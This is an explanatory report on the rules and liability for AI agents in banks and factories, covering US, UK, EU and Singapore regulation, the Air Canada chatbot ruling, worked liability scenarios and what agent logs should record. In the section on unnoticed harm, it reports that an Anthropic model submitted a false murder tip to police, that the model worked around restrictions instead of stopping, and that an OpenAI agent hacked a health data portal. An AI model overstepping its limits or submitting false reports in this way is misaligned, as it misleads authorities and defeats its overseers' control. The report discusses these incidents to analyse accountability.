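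The OCC also wants the people who approve an agent's actions to have the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or stop them, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. A bank that gave each reviewer hundreds of payments an hour would have trouble meeting that standard. The OCC doesn't specify what share of mistakes reviewers must catch or how many actions each can review, so a bank would have to produce its own evidence that its reviews work, such as the share of planted mistakes that reviewers catch.

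The OCC is also concerned about agents that keep running normally while doing the wrong thing. Ordinary monitoring detects a crash, but an agent that sends every payment to the wrong country may show no technical fault. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the suggested safeguards include limits on how fast an agent can act, tested fallback processes and procedures for compensating customers.

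None of this creates new requirements. The OCC uses words such as "may" and "could" throughout, and it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. But examiners are likely to raise the listed topics, so a bank would be unwise to ignore them.

The framework also covers only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. BNY's main bank has a charter from New York State, so the Federal Reserve and the state regulator supervise it instead. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The state agencies' umbrella group published its own framework in September, with risk tiers, questions that examiners may ask and documents they may request.

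### Agents bought from vendors

A bank that buys an agent generally remains accountable to its regulator for what the agent does. The OCC extends the bank's accountability to cover "fourth parties", such as the developer of a language model inside a vendor's product. The bank may have no contract with that developer and may not know when the model changes. Mayer Brown recommends contracts that specify what the agent may do and when it must stop and ask a person.

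Meanwhile, the agencies have proposed replacing their 2023 general guidance on suppliers, which banks often applied to every supplier regardless of risk, with a less prescriptive version. They took comments until 16 November 2026. Under the proposal, a bank could accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical or alternatives are limited, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. Both conditions could easily apply to a bank that relies on one of the few developers of leading models.

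### Duties to clients who receive advice

The main US duties for financial advice apply whether a person or an AI agent prepares it. A broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest under a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Regulation Best Interest. An investment adviser owes clients a fiduciary duty, which includes giving advice that suits their circumstances. If an agent recommends a ten-year bond to a couple who need the money next year, the firm can't defend the recommendation by saying that the agent produced it.

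Firms must also supervise the work their agents do. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. A qualified person could approve each email an agent drafts or check a sample, depending on the risk. If an assistant answers clients overnight, the firm needs a way to find bad answers without a supervisor reading every message before it is sent.

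Record-keeping matters more with agents because their work is harder to reconstruct. Brokers generally have to keep business communications for at least three years, and advisers must keep many of their records for five. A client's conversation with an assistant would normally count as a business communication. It is less clear how much of the agent's internal record, such as tool calls and unsent drafts, a firm must keep. Keeping these would be prudent, since the final message may not show that the agent looked at the wrong account.

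In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and work through so many steps that their decisions become hard to trace. To help firms meet existing rules, it suggested that they consider monitoring agents' access, deciding where a person needs to be involved, and logging what the agents do.

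The SEC has no separate rule for agents. In 2025 it withdrew a proposal that would have made firms eliminate certain conflicts of interest arising from predictive technology. But its examination priorities for fiscal year 2026 included whether firms supervise their use of AI properly and describe it accurately to clients. A wealth manager that advertises an "autonomous adviser" could therefore get into trouble if the product is a search tool and a person does the advising.

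The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has likewise chosen to rely on existing rules. Its rules on advice require recommendations to be suitable, and its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The duty covers more than individual recommendations. A firm whose assistant answers most customers well but regularly confuses people with poor English could fall short of it even if no single answer is false. Senior managers also answer for the areas they run. In January 2026 the FCA opened a review of how AI, including agents, could change retail financial services.

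### Singapore's proposed guidelines

Singapore has gone further than the US in setting out what it expects of firms. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, which explicitly cover generative AI and agents. MAS took comments until the end of January 2026. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once it issues a final version. The guidelines are separate from SAFR, the industry proposal for checking agents' actions as they happen.

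Under the proposal, a firm's board and senior management would oversee AI risk. The firm would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Systems with higher ratings would need stronger controls in areas such as data selection, testing, human oversight and monitoring in use. A small firm that uses an assistant only to summarise public reports could do much less than a bank whose agents assess borrowers.

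MAS guidelines aren't law, and breaching them isn't an offence in itself. But a breach can affect how MAS assesses a firm's risk, so the guidelines carry more weight than a voluntary industry standard.

### Credit decisions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets binding requirements for AI systems intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, which it classes as high-risk. This category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. It also excludes assessments of companies, so it would usually not cover an agent that evaluates a loan to a manufacturer, but it would cover one that evaluates the manufacturer's owner for a mortgage.

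The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and test its accuracy. The developer must also design the system to keep logs and to let people oversee it. A bank using the system must assign that oversight to competent people. Before using it for credit, the bank must also assess how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own credit agent also takes on the developer's duties.

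The Act requires developers to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but this doesn't guarantee that overseers will resist the bias. An on-screen warning may have little effect on a loan officer who has 30 seconds for each application.

The Act makes an exception to its high-risk category for systems that only do preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people, meaning that they evaluate personal characteristics such as financial situation or reliability. An agent that sorts documents into folders might qualify for the exception, but one that reads an applicant's spending and labels the applicant "unreliable" almost certainly would not, even if a loan officer signs every decision.

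These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law. Banks must still obey existing law on consumer credit, discrimination and data protection.

### Machines that learn

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It covers machinery that manufacturers sell or put into service in the EU and has special requirements for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions.

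Suppose a press uses machine learning to recognise a hand near the moving parts and stop in time. If the system counts as self-evolving, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by an EU country, has to take part in assessing it before the manufacturer can declare it safe. This applies whether a supplier sells the system as a separate safety component or the manufacturer builds it into the press. If the manufacturer builds it in, the notified body assesses only that system, not the whole press.

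A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. For example, a robot arm may learn a faster way to pack boxes only if it stays inside its safety fence. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that was trained during development but no longer changes once the machine is sold. The wording most naturally describes a system that keeps adapting. But a frozen model can also behave in ways its designers didn't expect, so a manufacturer would be wise to settle the question with a notified body early. Conventional safety functions still have to meet the usual requirements, and engineers often use standards such as IEC 61508 to meet them.

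Before the July 2026 amendment, a manufacturer of such a press would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Digital Omnibus largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The European Commission can instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through further legislation. Manufacturers avoid having to complete two overlapping assessments, but they won't know the full requirements until the Commission writes them.

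### Official guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published non-binding guidance on how to connect an agent safely to the machines a plant already runs. Most plants bought their machines years ago, so a law about new machines doesn't help them do this. The guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether AI is right for the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

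The agencies recommend sending data out of the operational technology (OT) network for analysis instead of giving an outside AI system permanent access to it. An attacker who took over a maintenance agent would then get the copied data but couldn't use that connection to stop a pump.

They also tell operators to ask suppliers whether a product contains AI, where its data goes, and whether the plant can switch the AI features off. These questions are especially useful for older equipment, because a supplier may add an AI assistant in a routine software update. Operators should test the AI before connecting it to live equipment and be able to run the process without it. The guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate, so plants have to decide how reliable the AI must be.

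### Agents that advise a plant

Finance rules mainly govern how firms behave, while machinery rules mainly apply to products before they are sold. The AI Act's rules on credit are a partial exception because they require an assessment of the system before use, though the developer can usually do this itself. The table compares four examples.

| System | Main rules | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that evaluates an EU consumer for a loan | EU AI Act from December 2027; existing credit and discrimination law | The developer before use; the bank and regulators afterwards |
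| Assistant that recommends investments to a US client | Best interest or fiduciary duty; supervision; record-keeping | The firm before and during use; examiners afterwards |
| Self-evolving system that stops a press when it detects a hand | EU Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | A notified body, before sale |
| Agent that drafts work orders for the same press | The employer's general duty to keep equipment safe; voluntary OT guidance | The plant, as it sees fit |

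Neither approach normally covers the last agent. It runs on office computers, performs no safety function and didn't come with the press, so the Machinery Regulation doesn't normally apply to it. The plant also has no financial regulator to ask about the agent's limits and supervision. The agent can still contribute to an injury. If it wrongly concludes that the press's light curtain (a beam that stops the machine when a hand breaks it) can wait another three months for inspection, and a planner agrees, the press may run with a faulty safeguard. This can happen even if the press was safe when the manufacturer sold it and the agent never sends it a command.

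The employer must still maintain the press, no matter who recommended the delay. But no rule requires anyone to measure how often the agent misses a fault before the plant relies on it. A bank's payment-repair agent may not have a published error rate either, though an examiner can at least ask the bank for one.

An agent can come under stricter rules when its tasks change. Letting it write commands to the press could count as a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation if the manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need certain additional protection. The plant would then take on the manufacturer's duties for the modified press. The AI Act also covers safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as gas, water and electricity supplies. These might include an agent that manages a safety alarm at a power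 station, but probably not one that only drafts work orders there.

Scheduling agents may be high-risk even if they don't control machinery, because the AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that gives the night shift to workers it rates as slow would probably qualify on that basis, but one that moves a job to whichever production line is free would not. If so, the factory using the first agent would have to prepare for the December 2027 deadline, as a bank does for its credit agent.

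## Who is responsible when an agent causes harm

Who is responsible for an accident depends on four questions: who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who pays, and who can explain what happened. Rules that apply before an accident don't settle who is responsible afterwards. Each question may have a different answer, and courts sometimes have to decide the first three without an answer to the fourth.

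### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline didn't accept claims after the trip. Moffatt paid full price for two flights and then couldn't get a partial refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages (Rivers, 2024).

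Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers. Rivers, the tribunal member, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because a chatbot is only part of a website. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and it paid for the loss that the wrong answer caused. Nobody explained why the chatbot gave that answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt, the customer, relied on a screenshot.

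Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it never showed the tribunal, so the case doesn't settle whether a clear disclaimer would have protected it.

English law would probably lead to a similar result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement isn't binding, but judges are likely to consider it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a firm can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent the way an employer is for a careless employee, because an AI isn't a legal person. The claimant has to show instead that a person or firm broke a contract or a duty of its own.

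A firm can't escape liability just because the agent made the choice. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deploying firm or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce compares AI to a child, whose limited independence doesn't usually break the legal link between an adult's carelessness and the harm.

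### Savings moved overnight

Suppose a British bank lets an agent move clients' idle cash into approved products without asking anyone. The agent moves £40,000 of one client's savings into a property fund that pays out only after six months' notice. The client needs the money next month to buy a flat, and has to borrow at a cost of £4,000. The client had told an adviser about the flat, but the adviser's note is in a system the agent can't read.

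The agent's transfer and several human decisions caused the loss. The bank put a fund with a long notice period on the approved list. The system integrator, the firm that connected the agent to the bank's systems, left out the advisers' notes.

The bank had the duty to make sure the investment suited the client, so the client can claim from the bank without working out which supplier made the mistake. If the bank refuses, the client can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers. The bank can then try to recover the money from the integrator, if their contract required the integrator to connect the notes, or from the agent's vendor, if the product didn't work as promised.

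The model's developer is the least likely to pay. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of it. A vendor that sells an agent specifically for moving savings can foresee this kind of loss much more easily.

Two people at the bank may also have to answer for the transfer. The UK's FCA expects a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI day to day and who is ultimately accountable, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The day-to-day supervisor might be an operations manager who reads a report of the night's transfers each morning. The accountable person is a senior manager. Under a regime dating from 2016, senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in the areas they run, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA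 publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains.

FCA guidance of 24 November 2026 confirms that a firm keeps this responsibility even if it bought the agent from someone else. The FCA can fine firms and ban individuals from regulated work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. These penalties are separate from the client's compensation, which the bank would normally pay.

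It is less clear what steps are reasonable when an agent acts alone. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent to the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance wanted to change the accountability model itself. However, CMS's *The Mills Review* describes the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question. A manager who insisted on tests with clients who needed their money soon, and acted on the results, would presumably be in a much better position than one who only signed a policy.

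### A postponed repair

Suppose an English factory lets an agent postpone repairs by up to 90 days. A cutting machine is due for a new brake in March. The agent sees normal readings and moves the job to June. In April a worker opens the guard to clear a jam, the worn brake stops the blade too slowly, and the worker loses a finger. The readings had come from a neighbouring machine because the integrator had connected the wrong sensor.

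| Party | Part in the accident | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplied a general-purpose model | Unlikely to owe the worker a duty |
| Agent vendor | Sold an agent that didn't check which machine the readings came from | May be liable if it should have known that such errors were likely, dangerous and hard for the factory to spot |
| System integrator | Connected the wrong sensor | May be liable if it was careless and an injury was foreseeable |
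| Factory | Let the agent postpone safety-related repairs | Liable to the worker |
| Planner, the named supervisor | Received a weekly list of 300 changed dates | Possibly careless, but the employer would normally pay |

The factory's position is the clearest because an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work is "non-delegable", meaning that the employer remains liable if it gives the task to someone else who does it badly. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks an employer would probably be liable even if it hadn't been negligent in allowing the use of AI. British employers must carry insurance for injuries to staff, so the worker should receive compensation. The factory or its insurer can then seek a contribution from the integrator and the vendor.

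The worker would still have to prove that the postponement caused the injury. If the new brake would have been just as slow, the agent's mistake made no difference. Somebody therefore needs to measure how slow the old brake is before the factory throws it away.

### The EU's new product liability law

In an EU country, the worker might also be able to claim from the vendor without proving carelessness. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The worker has to prove an injury, a defect and a link between the two. If the technology makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, the worker may only need to show that it is likely. The court then presumes it unless the vendor disproves it. A factory that builds an agent for its own use counts as the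 manufacturer.

The vendor might reply that its agent supplied only information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. That argument looks weak because the exclusion is aimed at things like e-books and media files. But courts haven't settled the question for agents that give advice.

The directive wouldn't help the bank's client because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. A client in the EU would therefore have to rely mainly on contract, financial regulation and national law.

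The new rules apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An agent that a factory installed in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies the agent. Member states also have to write the rules into national law. By June 2026 ten had published drafts and only Hungary had adopted a law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties, so workers may be unable to use the new rules against a vendor until their country has adopted them.

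British law on defective products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending the law to software and AI systems. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year.

### Contracts and insurance

Contracts determine how much of the cost the deploying firm can pass on. Suppose the bank's agent made the same mistake with 300 clients, and the bank owes them £450,000. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, vendor contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees. If the vendor charges £120,000 a year, the bank can recover at most £120,000 and must bear the other £330,000. A vendor that accepts a higher cap may be unable to pass the cost on to the model's developer, a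 position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle".

A liability cap in the bank's contract doesn't limit what the bank owes its clients, and one in the factory's contract doesn't limit what the vendor owes an injured worker under the EU directive. Caps can still determine how the factory and the vendor split the cost of compensating the worker, so a careful factory may have to pay for harm caused by the vendor's carelessness.

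Insurance may not cover the harm an AI agent causes. Since 1 January 2026, standard wording from Verisk, an American insurance-data company, has let US insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, American Banker reports. These policies mainly cover injuries to outsiders and damage to their property. Professional liability insurance usually covers claims over unsuitable investments, and separate policies usually cover injuries to a company's own staff. In such cases, the exclusion could therefore matter most to the agent's vendor, which might have no insurance when the injured worker sues. A factory should ask for proof of the vendor's cover before it signs, because a legal right to compensation is of little use if the vendor can't pay.

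### Whether anyone deserves the blame

A firm can owe compensation even if nobody behaved badly. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. He held that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine follows rules that its makers didn't write and its operators can't foresee, so neither group has enough control. The machine can't be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

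Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap in responsibility appears depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. A bank that uses an agent, for example, chose to use it, set its limits and keeps the savings in wages. It could also have chosen a product that asks an adviser before acting.

Matthias's argument also fails to distinguish predicting a particular error from predicting how often errors will happen. If tests show that a bank's agent misjudges one client in 1,000, the bank knows that using it to move 20,000 clients' money will harm about 20 of them, even though it can't predict which ones. That knowledge is enough to make the bank responsible for going ahead. The Taskforce's test is similar, because it depends on whether that kind of act was foreseeable, rather than the particular act.

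This reply covers most of what banks and factories now do with agents, but it leaves a gap when an agent does something that no reasonable test would have revealed. According to A&O Shearman, the Taskforce accepts that courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. In those cases, it may be fairer to make the firm pay because it benefits from the agent than to pretend someone was careless.

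Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming a person who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared such people to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, crews had to make sense of complex automation as it failed.

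The factory planner could easily become a moral crumple zone. Checking 300 changes a week at one minute each would take five hours, and the planner's list didn't show which sensor the agent had used. The planner technically could have stopped the postponement, but the manager who allowed the agent to move brake repairs had much more control over the outcome.

The senior managers regime partly avoids this problem by holding someone senior to the person who clicks "approve" responsible. But a bank could make a senior manager responsible for hundreds of agents without providing the staff to monitor them. A named manager deserves blame only if they could have narrowed the agent's limits, paid for better checks or switched the agent off.

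### Harm that goes unnoticed

An agent that runs continuously can cause harm for weeks before anyone checks on it. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police website, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

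An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". There was a similar delay with an earlier group of incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The first dated from April, but Anthropic did not start reviewing the transcripts until 23 July.

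Anthropic was both the developer and the operator, so there was no question of which company in a supply chain was responsible. Criminal responsibility is harder to assign, because Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to "a person" who knows that the information is false. The model isn't a person, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. There seems to be a gap of the kind Matthias described, but only in blame for the lie itself. Anthropic can still answer for running the test on live websites and for taking so long to check the results.

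Most of the incidents in Anthropic's October report involved what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company said the incidents had minimal real-world impact. It switched off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A bank can't as easily switch off an agent that it relies on to make payments.

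Small harms are even harder to notice. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 transactions a day and overcharges 50 different clients by £3 each day. After 72 days, 3,600 clients will have lost a total of £10,800. If one client in 500 complains, the bank will have received about seven complaints, and staff may treat each as an isolated mistake. A single error of £10,800 would probably come to light much sooner. Since nobody is likely to sue over £3, the bank has to look for such patterns itself and repay people who never complained.

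### What a log must hold

Many logs record only what an agent did. An entry such as "brake replacement moved from March to June" doesn't show that the agent had read the wrong sensor. To reconstruct an event, investigators also need a record of the information the agent received and the conditions under which it acted.

| What to record | What it could reveal in the two cases |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, harness, tools and settings | Whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour |
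| Instructions, permissions and limits at the time | Whether the bank had allowed funds with a notice period |
| The request or event that started the task | Why the agent reviewed this client's savings that night |
| Everything the model received, including any shortened history | That the note about the flat was missing |
| Every tool call and result, including failures and refusals | That the readings came from the wrong machine |
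| The result of each automatic check | Whether any check considered the notice period |
| What a reviewer saw, when, and what they decided | Whether the planner could have known that the job was a brake repair |
| What changed in other systems | When the money moved and whether technicians received the new date |
| The reason the model gave | What it wrote at the time, which may not be why it acted |
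| When someone found the problem and whom they told | How long the harm continued |

The firm should store these records where the agent can't change them. Its contracts should give it access to the parts that the vendor and the model's developer hold.

With a complete record, engineers can rerun the case. If the agent moves the client's savings in 97 of 100 reruns without the adviser's note but in only two of 100 with it, the missing note very probably caused the transfer. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent's output varies. A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects such experiments to help prove causation. They are possible only while the same version of the model is available, so a firm may need to run them soon after an accident.

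Poor record-keeping can also count against the firm responsible. Mandagere explains that an English court may treat the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's failure to record something made the case harder to prove. Under the EU directive, courts presume a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. That presumption may not help the injured worker, because no EU rule clearly requires a work-order agent to keep a log.

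Claims can arrive long after an accident. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A factory that deletes its logs after 90 days could therefore lose the evidence it needs to recover money from the vendor.

### Few public cases so far

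There appear to be few, if any, well-documented public cases of a bank or manufacturer losing money because its own language-model agent made a mistake. Most known incidents happened outside banking and manufacturing, including those involving Air Canada's chatbot, Anthropic's tests and an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian health data portal. The Binance theft was an attack rather than an agent's own error.

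Older trading software shows how large such a loss could be. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight bore the loss and paid a $12 million penalty. The program wasn't an AI agent, but the SEC held the firm responsible for its controls, as it probably would today.

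The shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. People may therefore have caught many of the agents' mistakes. Firms also have little reason to publicise the mistakes that got through, and may record a wrong payment as an ordinary processing error. The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. This would give the regulator a better count, but the public would benefit only if the FCA published the results.
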